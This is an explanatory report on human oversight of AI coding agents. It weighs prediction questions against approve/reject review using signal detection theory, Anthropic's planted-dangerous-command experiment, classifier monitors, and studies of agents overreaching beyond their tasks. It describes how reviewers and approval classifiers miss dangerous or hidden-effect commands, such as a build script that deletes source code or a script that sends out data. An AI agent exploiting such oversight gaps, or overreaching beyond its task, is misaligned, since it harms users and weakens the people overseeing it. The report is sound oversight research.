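# Does asking human reviewers of AI to predict outcomes, rather than approve or reject, make them more accurate?

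## The proposal, and what would count as an improvement

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task, and they measure its effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. It usually takes the form of approve/reject review, in which a reviewer sees an AI output or proposed action and decides whether to allow it. One proposal for improving this review is to ask the reviewer for a prediction instead of a verdict. The reviewer predicts what will happen, or what will turn out to be true, as a probability or a yes-or-no forecast, and a separate rule turns that prediction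 into a decision.

A coding agent, a program in which a language model writes and runs software on someone's computer, might request permission to run the command `python3 setup.py`. The prompt usually reads "Approve?", but it could instead read "How likely is this to destroy data the user wants?" *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, uses this command as an example. It looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In 31 of the reports, the prompt told the user too little because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in working products consist of a raw command on a single line, and that "Allow this action?" on its own leaves the user more or less guessing.

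To approve or reject a command, a reviewer has to guess what it will do and judge how much risk is worth running, whereas predicting the outcome requires only the guess. A reviewer who has no idea what the command does will do badly at both tasks.

### What the reviewer could predict

The question about lost data concerns an event in the world. A reviewer could instead predict whether the AI is right, for example whether the agent's statement that a folder holds only temporary files is true. The reviewer could also predict what the AI will do later, such as whether the agent, once it has permission to run this script, will go on to publish the result in a public repository. Or the reviewer could predict someone else's verdict, such as the verdict of a senior engineer who has the full logs and an hour to read them.

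These differ in how soon and how reliably anyone can learn the answer. The engineer can rule on a sample of cases within a day. If the agent is working in a sealed copy of the system, its next step can be observed within minutes. Data loss may be discovered only weeks later, and only if the reviewer let the command run. Rejected actions therefore leave no outcome to score, which is called the problem of selective labels.

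These predictions also differ in how much of the decision they already contain. Predicting that files will vanish doesn't settle whether the loss matters, while predicting that the engineer would say no already includes the engineer's weighing of costs, along with any prejudices and blind spots. Because of these differences, success with one kind of prediction is weak evidence about the others.

### From a probability to a decision

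Let *a* be the cost of approving a harmful action and *r* the cost of rejecting a harmless one, and count correct decisions as free. If the probability of harm is *p*, approving costs *p* × *a* on average and rejecting costs (1 − *p*) × *r*. Rejecting is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > *r* / (*a* + *r*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If losing the data would be 19 times as bad as a needless refusal, then *a* is 19, *r* is 1, and the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) give the same figure for medicine in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. A doctor who treats everyone with at least a 5% risk of a disease in effect counts an untreated case as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

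Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of data loss at 20%. If asked for a yes-or-no forecast, the reviewer should answer "no harm", which will be correct four times in five. Approving would still be a mistake, because its average loss is 3.8, compared with 0.8 for refusing. A decision should be judged by whether it was the best choice given the forecast and the stakes, so a harmless outcome would not make the approval right. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) makes this point with the example of someone who reads the weather forecast and takes an umbrella, which is not a mistake just because the day stays dry.

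Physicians know this reasoning as the threshold model. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat once a streptococcal infection seems likely enough that the expected benefit outweighs the harm. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which assigns a value to each of the four combinations of treatment and disease. In that version, *a* corresponds to how much worse off a sick patient is without treatment than with it, and *r* to how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without.

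Both depend on the setting. If the user has a backup, and restoring it takes no longer than working around a refusal, *a* equals *r* and the threshold rises to 50%. The reviewer who forecast 20% should then approve, though the forecast has not changed.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer's errors depend on two properties, whichever question the reviewer answers. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells bad cases from good ones, and the criterion is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before rejecting. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, quantifies both. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) presents a beginner's version in which every case yields some amount of evidence on a single scale. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average than harmless ones, but the bell curves for the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between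 the centres of the curves, and the criterion is the point on the scale beyond which the reviewer rejects.

The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives *d′* as *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve.

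If 20 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, the base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are harmful, is 2%. In this example, the two curves are equally wide and the reviewer's *d′* is 1.5. With a high criterion that produces false alarms on only 1% of harmless actions, the reviewer catches about 4 of the 20 harmful actions and wrongly rejects about 10 harmless ones. With a lower criterion that raises the false-alarm rate to 16%, the same reviewer catches about 14 and wrongly rejects about 157. Accuracy drops from 97% to 84%, and *d′* is still 1.5. But if a missed harmful action counts 19 times as much as a wrongly rejected harmless one, the weighted total of errors falls from about 312 to 273, because catching ten more harmful actions subtracts about 186 and the additional rejections add about 147.

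| Rule for rejecting | Harmful actions caught (of 20) | Harmless actions rejected (of 980) | Accuracy | Total cost at 19:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reject | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 380 |
| Probability of harm above 50% | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | 98.0% | 368 |
| High criterion (1% false alarms) | 4 | 10 | 97.4% | 312 |
| Probability of harm above 5% | 11 | 82 | 90.9% | 254 |
| Low criterion (16% false alarms) | 14 | 157 | 83.7% | 273 |

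Approving every action ties for the highest accuracy in the table, at 98%, but has the highest loss. The rule with the lowest loss rejects an action exactly when the evidence puts the probability of harm above 5%, so the threshold formula and signal detection theory give the same answer. *Measuring the Human Contribution* expresses the optimum as a ratio. With 49 harmless actions for each harmful one, and a missed harmful action counting 19 times as much as a wrongly rejected harmless one, the reviewer should reject once the evidence is 49/19, or about 2.6, times as typical of a harmful action as of a harmless one. If the reviewer were better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, with a *d′* of 2, the 5% rule would reduce the loss to about 183.

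A prediction question could therefore reduce the harm from errors in two ways. Reviewers might notice more, which would raise *d′*, or they might notice the same things as before and reject more readily. The second would also be useful, but a manager could perhaps achieve it without changing the question, by telling reviewers to be more suspicious.

Experiments show that people's criterion can shift without a detectable change in their sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a stated theme was present, some of them with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence before saying the theme was present than people working alone, but their sensitivity and accuracy did not differ detectably. Participants who could explore the evidence but got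 no recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as those without any AI. Task knowledge was associated with higher sensitivity but not with a different criterion, so expertise did not protect people from the shift.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers shifted their criterion in the other direction, toward rejection. The models judged restaurant recommendations that came with accounts, of varying length, of how an assistant had supposedly checked them. As the accounts grew more detailed, the rate at which the most susceptible model wrongly rejected correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while detection of real errors stayed near 100% across the models. People may not behave that way, but the measurement problem is the same for them, because a reviewer who rejects more may only be warier rather than more accurate.

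### Scoring a probability

When reviewers give probabilities instead of verdicts, we can check their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the actions to which a well-calibrated reviewer gives a 20% chance of harm, about one in five does harm. Calibration is useful but not enough, because a reviewer who answered "2%" for every one of the 1,000 actions above would be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell the harmful actions from the harmless ones.

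The Brier score, which meteorologists adopted in the 1950s to grade weather forecasts, reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for none), averaged over cases, and lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if nothing goes wrong and 0.64 if something does. Reviewers get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 20% can expect an average of 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by rounding down to zero. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper. Hullman and colleagues recommend them because researchers can then treat the answers as statements of belief and decide afterwards how heavily to weigh each kind of error.

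But a good Brier score does not guarantee good decisions. Assel and colleagues compared two imaginary tests for a condition that 20% of patients have and that is dangerous to miss. One test catches 95% of the sick but clears only half of the healthy. The other catches half of the sick and clears 95% of the healthy. When they treated the results as forecasts of 0 or 1, the test that misses half the sick had a much better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41 (lower is better). A measure that weights errors by their harm, at a 5% threshold, ranked the other test higher.

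This problem is worse when harms are rare. In the 1,000-action example, a reviewer who always says "0%" earns a Brier score of 0.0200, and one who always says "2%" earns 0.0196. Both scores look excellent, but neither reviewer has distinguished any dangerous command from a safe one. A trial that reported better Brier scores after changing the question would still have to show how reviewers judged the harmful cases.

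### Errors that lean one way

Reviewers also make systematic errors, and on permission prompts they may lean toward approval. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. In signal detection terms, such a lean means that the criterion for rejecting an action is too high for the stakes. A high approval rate alone doesn't establish a lean, because a flawless reviewer of the 1,000 actions would approve 98% of them. It also doesn't show what reviewers want, since repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners.

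A reviewer treats groups unequally when they need less evidence to reject one group's cases than another's, or when they interpret the evidence less accurately for one group. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that anyone looking for unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. This matters for the proposal because a single threshold for everyone treats equal risks equally, but can still reject harmless cases from one group more often than from another if their base rates differ.

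Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. The AI Act names this bias, but it is hard to prove in a particular case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a company that sells software for choosing job candidates and sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether the customer's overseer must accept the company's idea of fairness as the correct answer, and without a correct answer nobody can show that the software caused the overseer to make a mistake. The article concludes that expert testimony appears to be the only workable proof for now.

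A case's place in the queue can also change how it is decided, which is called an order effect. One proposed cause is decision fatigue, the disputed claim that making many decisions in a row worsens the later ones or pushes them toward the easy default. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain that a falling catch rate alone doesn't show whether sensitivity is falling or the criterion for flagging a case is rising. False alarms rise in the first case and fall in the second, but in monitoring tasks they are often close to zero from the start, which leaves little room to see the difference.

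Hullman and colleagues found 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 of them gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best answer, which weakens many published claims of bias. A comparison of predictions with approve/reject decisions can have the same problem. Reviewers who aren't told that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm will assume some other ratio. If the experimenter then applies a 5% threshold to the predictions but leaves the approve/reject group to guess the ratio, the experiment tests the value of knowing the ratio rather than the value of asking for predictions.

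### Where a prediction question could help, and where it could hurt

The simplest argument for the proposal is that reviewers no longer set the threshold for approval. An organisation can decide once how serious each kind of error is, apply the same cut-off to every case, and change it when circumstances change without retraining anyone. How much this helps depends on where reviewers go wrong. Hullman and colleagues trace lost performance to four steps: starting from the wrong base rate, misreading the evidence, updating badly on it, and choosing the wrong action given one's beliefs. A rule that converts probabilities into decisions can correct only the last of these. Reviewers who approve a dangerous script because they did not read it will also give it a low probability of causing harm.

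Probabilities carry more information than approve-or-reject verdicts. A reviewer might approve two actions, one they think has a 1% chance of causing harm and another they put at 15%. If they report those probabilities, a supervisor can send the riskier action for a second review. Probabilities from several reviewers can also be averaged. If a reviewer ranks actions correctly but consistently underestimates their risk, the organisation can find the error by scoring predictions against outcomes, then adjust its cut-off. For example, it could account for the fact that actions the reviewer rates at 2% do harm 6% of the time. Scoring also gives reviewers feedback that a count of approvals does not.

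A question about lost data may also draw attention to consequences that reviewers can overlook when asked "Approve?" This is the only benefit that might raise sensitivity, and it is the least certain. Changing the screen could also provide it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools show the consequences and reversibility of actions more clearly, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests that kind of change while keeping the approve-or-deny question. Its 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four displays. Two of the displays contained the same facts, but one listed them in chronological order and the other organized them around the combined effect of the agent's actions. A fair trial of prediction questions would need a comparison group that uses the improved screen with the approve-or-deny question.

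However, a forecast leaves out values that a verdict can include. The command might be very unlikely to destroy anything and still be something the user has forbidden, or intrude on a colleague's private files. "Harm" also covers both a lost scratch file and a lost customer database, and no single threshold suits both. Accurate predictions also don't reliably lead to better results when an institution uses them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an observational study suggesting that an early-warning system for school dropouts in Wisconsin had weak or no effects on how students fared.

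The form of the prediction also matters. An honest reviewer who must answer yes or no to "Will this cause harm?" says yes only when harm is more likely than not. In the example of the 1,000 actions, a reviewer using that 50% cut-off catches fewer than one of the 20 harmful ones, which is worse than the reviewer with the high criterion does by ordinary approval and rejection. Giving percentages avoids this problem, but a 5% threshold requires reviewers to tell a 3% risk from an 8% one, and their estimates may not be that precise.

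Finally, predicting outcomes may take reviewers more effort than approving or rejecting. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per case when they explored the evidence without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds when the AI gave them one. Neither group was answering the kind of prediction question proposed here, but the gap gives some idea of how much longer closer thought takes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who face hundreds of prompts in a session and turn the prompts off altogether. Twenty more seconds on each of 300 prompts would add an hour and forty minutes.

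## Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time

A coding agent works in a loop. The language model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The software around the model, called the harness, runs the action, refuses it or asks the user whether to allow it, then feeds the result back to the model. One session can contain hundreds of these steps. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*.

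Harnesses usually check a command's text against a list of patterns to determine whether to ask the user for approval. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comes with 120 of these rules, and users can add their own from the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a Codex prompt for a dense one-line script that replaces a word in a file. One option is to run the script and never be asked again about `sed -i`, the editing command inside it.

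Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. When prompts appear, users approve 97% of them.

Developers give mixed accounts of how closely they read permission requests. Of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who said they carefully check most or all of the code their agents write, 61% did so. Both surveys rely on self-reports and don't measure how many dangerous commands are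 approved.

### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct measurement of whether reviewers catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and had them work in an environment built for the purpose. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about.

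Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model that reviews actions in the user's place, and it blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. Adding the testers' rejections to the classifier's would therefore have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, with 110 commands still allowed.

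With this many people, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two points either way, so the testers did miss most of the dangerous commands. It is harder to say what the number means for other reviewers.

The testers were paid to get through a session and had no project of their own at stake, so they may have read less closely than a developer who could lose a week's work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. It is therefore unclear whether they were more or less careful than developers working on their own projects.

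Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands later in the session, about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than track the same people over time. Anthropic reports that the swap came "partway through" but not whether its position was random. If it was random and everyone's session was long enough, the early and late groups should have been alike, and the command's position would explain the drop. But if the swap came after a set amount of time, for example, the testers who had reached 50 prompts by then would have been the fastest clickers, who might have missed the command at any point. Even if the positions were random, the cause could be tiredness (researchers disagree about its effect on decisions) or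 a growing expectation that every prompt is harmless.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison, and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but wants independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting attacks. Results were less favourable in an outside test, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which ran auto mode, with an OpenAI model as its classifier, on 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 62.7% of them, compared with 71.6% for an agent with no approval step. The 89% therefore applies to commands that look dangerous, and is weak evidence of how well auto mode handles commands whose harm is hidden.

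### The missing false-alarm rate

Anthropic reports how often testers rejected dangerous commands but not how often they rejected harmless ones (their false-alarm rate). Without that rate, nobody can calculate the testers' sensitivity or criterion. The table uses the model of two equally wide bell curves to show how much both depend on that rate, with a different assumed rate in each row.

| Harmless prompts rejected (assumed) | *d′* implied by catching 13.6% | Dangerous commands caught if testers rejected 10% of harmless prompts | Harmless prompts they would have to reject to catch 89% |
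|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.55 | 61% | 37% |
| 3% | 0.78 | 31% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 14% | 85% |

If the testers almost never rejected a harmless prompt, they could tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones fairly well but were very reluctant to reject any. Making them warier would then have more than quadrupled the number of dangerous prompts they caught. If they rejected one harmless prompt in ten, they could barely tell the two kinds apart, and making them warier would mostly have led them to reject more harmless prompts. The middle row uses the rate at which Claude Code's users reject prompts of all kinds, which is a reasonable guess but comes from people other than the testers.

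In all of these cases, reviewers who matched the classifier just by being warier would have rejected too many ordinary actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. Combined with the 89%, that would give a *d′* of about 3.9, although the two figures come from different tests and versions. In the March test, the classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and Anthropic advised against substituting it for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

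The pooled figures could also combine two kinds of tester. If 86% approved everything without reading and the other 14% read every prompt and judged it perfectly, the group would still catch about 14% of the commands it should reject, with no false alarms. A lower criterion or a prediction question would help the non-readers only if it made them read the command first, and they could type "1%" about as quickly as they could click "Approve".

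### Why rejecting more plans is not evidence of better review

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. They may well do so, but the rejection rates alone don't show it. A flawless reviewer would produce the same rates if 39% of plans and 3% of requests were unsuitable, and so would someone who rejected plans and requests at random at those rates.

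A plan also gives users more to object to. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt their agents, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many rejected plans may be safe but not what the user wanted. To compare accuracy, an experimenter would have to plant known faults in plans, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in prompts, and count how many sound plans people rejected.

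Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison has a similar weakness, because users picked the mode themselves and may choose manual approval when their work is riskier.

### Rules about consequences

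*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to the idea that reviewers would do better if they thought about consequences. In its experiment, 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by adding $12 of travel insurance to a trip or reading the user's private messages.

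Yan compared three permission designs:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people worked with a language model that let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to them, including all seven that overreached.
- 35 people began by writing rules for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or must never do it.

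The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% among those who approved each action separately. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their blocking rate was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the language model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

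Participants who wrote rules explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in their group. Only 15 ran automatically, so lax rules were not the main reason. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the action came up. When asked to approve an overreaching action, they did so 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for people who judged every action. Of the 23 rule-writers who got a request to read private messages, 17 allowed it, compared with 12 of 34 people in the group that judged every action.

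This is discouraging for the proposal. The rule-writers had to decide what they thought about spending, publishing, deletion and privacy before the day began, yet they let more through. Thinking about consequences in general terms evidently doesn't guarantee stricter review. Participants also didn't always stick to their earlier answers. Of the overreaching actions that came up for approval, 56 matched an example that the same participant had answered "never" to before the task, and participants approved 24 of them.

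But the experiment can't show that thinking about consequences caused the difference. All three groups were thinking about consequences to some extent, because everyone saw the same plain-language description of each action, including the amount, recipient or data involved, and answered eight questions beforehand about what an assistant should do unprompted. The rule-writers also made decisions at a different time and saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18. They never had to judge actions they had already banned, so they saw only the kinds of requests they had been willing to consider. Perhaps having rules in place made them feel protected, but Yan did not collect their reasons.

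Nineteen of the 35 rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended, when Yan was filling the smallest group. Including them does not explain the result, because the gap was 25 points without them.

It is also unclear whether the rule-writers judged worse or were only more permissive. Five of the eleven necessary actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically for the rule-writers, so their false-alarm rate isn't comparable with that of people who judged every action. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, so allowing the assistant to phone the airport counted as a mistake even if the participant was glad to have it do so. The participants also made no forecasts. A rule such as "never delete anything" rejects a whole class of actions in advance, so the study compares several forms of approve/reject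 review with one another.

### Commands without their effects

Yan's participants could read what they were approving, but users of coding agents often see a command without its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete old build files and rebuild the program. A file in the project determines what `clean` deletes. In one project it removes only the old build files, and in another it also removes the source code and its entire history. The approval prompt is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who sees only the prompt can't tell which will happen.

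To measure this problem, they paired each of their 102 dangerous tasks with a safe twin that had the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. Their approver was a language model instead of a person. They varied what it knew:

| What the AI approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
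| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

For the middle row, the model predicted the effects from the command and the files it refers to. For the bottom row, the researchers ran the command in a sealed copy of the system and reported what had changed. With predictions, harm fell sharply and no more safe twins were blocked. Some of that gain may have come from reading the files, which the approver in the top row didn't have to do. But the predictions left the approver too unsure to let the safe twins through, and only the reports of what had changed solved that problem. People may respond differently, though they would have the same incomplete information.

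People may not read a command's effects even when they are shown on screen. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. In the game, the script sent data to an outside server, and the agent's history just above the prompt showed the line that did so. Players approved the command 64.7% of the time. They approved the three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send out data or run untrusted code.

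However, uninformative prompts can't explain most of Anthropic's result. The swapped commands were clearly dangerous as written, and the classifier caught 89% of them using little more than the user's messages and the agent's commands. The testers had enough information to catch far more than 13.6% of them.

### Rare dangers

The other leading explanation is that people tend to miss what they rarely see. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, call this the low-prevalence effect. In one baggage-screening experiment described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect.

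People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because their criterion shifts and they need more evidence before saying "present". In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the same observers found 58% of targets when half the images contained one, and 40% when a tenth did. Their false alarms also fell, from 2% to 0.4%. Those averages correspond to a *d′* of about 2.3 with common targets and 2.4 with rare ones, so the observers could tell images with a target from those without about equally well in both conditions.

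*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because larger studies found smaller shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

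Anthropic's testers faced this situation. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row has good reason to expect another. Wauters's players knew they were hunting for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. They missed about a third of the threats, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%. The players were also quick to block harmless commands. For example, they refused a command that only clears out old build files 45% of the time. A lower criterion for blocking would produce both more catches and more false alarms. But the players were volunteers who faced different commands in a game, so the contrast is only suggestive.

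Results from visual search may not carry over fully to permission prompts. The criterion shift is larger when observers learn after every image whether they were right. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time without feedback, the shift reverses, and people count more things as targets as targets become rarer. A user who approves a command usually isn't told whether the choice was right, but does see the agent carry on with nothing visibly broken, which may have much the same effect as feedback.

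If rarity only makes reviewers need more evidence before calling a command dangerous, asking for a probability could catch some of the dangers they miss. A reviewer who would have clicked "Approve" might put the chance of harm at 8%, and a rule with a 5% threshold would then stop the command. But rarity can also make people stop looking sooner, which researchers treat as a separate effect. A threshold can't help if the reviewer gives up before reading the command. Caruso and colleagues analysed tasks in which observers answered "present" or "absent", so their results can't show how many missed dangers a probability rating would catch.

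A more direct remedy is to make dangers less rare by planting some. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added images with known targets to a search task and told people afterwards whether they had answered correctly. This reduced misses, but mainly for the kinds of target they had planted. It drew people's attention to the features of those targets without changing how much evidence they needed before reporting a target. If the same holds for coding agents, planting fake commands to delete files might make users better at spotting deletions without helping them notice a command that leaks a password.

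## Whether a long run of decisions makes reviewers worse

Decision fatigue is one possible reason why Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. It is also sometimes used to argue for prediction questions. If giving verdicts tires reviewers, those who only forecast, and leave the verdict to a rule, might stay accurate for longer. This would work only if making decisions makes later judgments worse, and making predictions does so to a lesser degree.

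### The parole judges

The most famous evidence of decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days, mostly on requests for parole. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and two food breaks divided the day into three sessions. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost none by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

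Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated rulings drain judges' mental resources, making them more likely to choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Rejections did seem easier, as they took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written verdicts were about half as long. When the analysis included both the number of cases already heard and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. The researchers took this as a hint that making decisions tires judges more than the passage of time does, but the two measures rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

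Daniel Kahneman retold the study in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and it became a standard argument for automation. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) describes how writers on AI in law cite it in response to worries about biased algorithms, arguing that software at least doesn't get hungry.

The conclusion depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. According to Danziger and colleagues, the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the judge learned the details only when the prisoner appeared. But Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and were told that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners are less likely to get parole at any hour. Lawyers with several clients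 may also have presented their strongest case first.

Danziger and colleagues replied that cases were not ordered by prison, that few lawyers had several clients, and that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. Chatziathanasiou finds this inconclusive. Their data on prisons covered only five of the 50 days, and they didn't report whether controlling for lawyers made the decline smaller. A fall from 65% to 50%, for example, would still be a decline, but a far less alarming one.

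*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) showed that a judge who never tires could produce a similar curve. Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of them favourable, with favourable rulings taking longer, as in the real data. The simulated judge had an hour per session. If the next case looked too long to fit, the judge took the break and heard it afterwards. Almost any case fit with 15 minutes left, but with 5 minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases and 46% of unfavourable ones did, so only about 13% of the cases that still fit were favourable. The favourable cases that didn't fit were heard first in the next session, which raised the favourable rate at its start to about 45%.

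Glöckner lists gaps in this explanation. It requires judges to have some clue to how long a case will take, perhaps the thickness of the file, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges had no advance details. Without any clue, the simulated decline shrinks to about 15 percentage points, and appears only if similar rulings tend to follow one another and the analyst drops the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study did. Postponed cases also can't easily explain why judges were so lenient first thing in the morning. Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a fall of 15 to 45 points. The order of cases, fatigue or both would have to explain the rest. Glöckner couldn't check further because the suppliers of the data didn't allow Danziger and colleagues to share it.

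The size of the decline is itself a reason for doubt. Psychologists often express an effect as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, and Glöckner converts the fall in favourable rulings to a *d* of 1.96. In *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (2017), the psychologist Daniël Lakens notes that this is about as large as the height difference between Dutch men and women, some 13 centimetres. He argues that if hunger affected the mind that strongly, people would notice it without a study, and doctors wouldn't schedule surgery before lunch. He concludes that psychologists should stop citing the finding. His argument is strong against an effect of that size, but a much smaller effect could still exist alongside the confounders.

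The study recorded how often judges granted requests, but not whether the prisoners they released went on to offend. Even an undisputed decline in the grant rate would therefore not show that tired judges judge less well. The decline suggests a shift in the judges' criterion, but their sensitivity remains unknown.

### Ego depletion in the laboratory

The parole study is based on a theory called ego depletion, which holds that self-control uses up a limited mental resource, leaving less for the next task. In a typical experiment, researchers compare how people perform on a demanding task after either another demanding task or an easy one.

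Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, ran one such experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. They found a *d* of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. On Lakens's height scale, the estimate corresponds to a gap of about 3 millimetres, and the top of the interval to about a centimetre.

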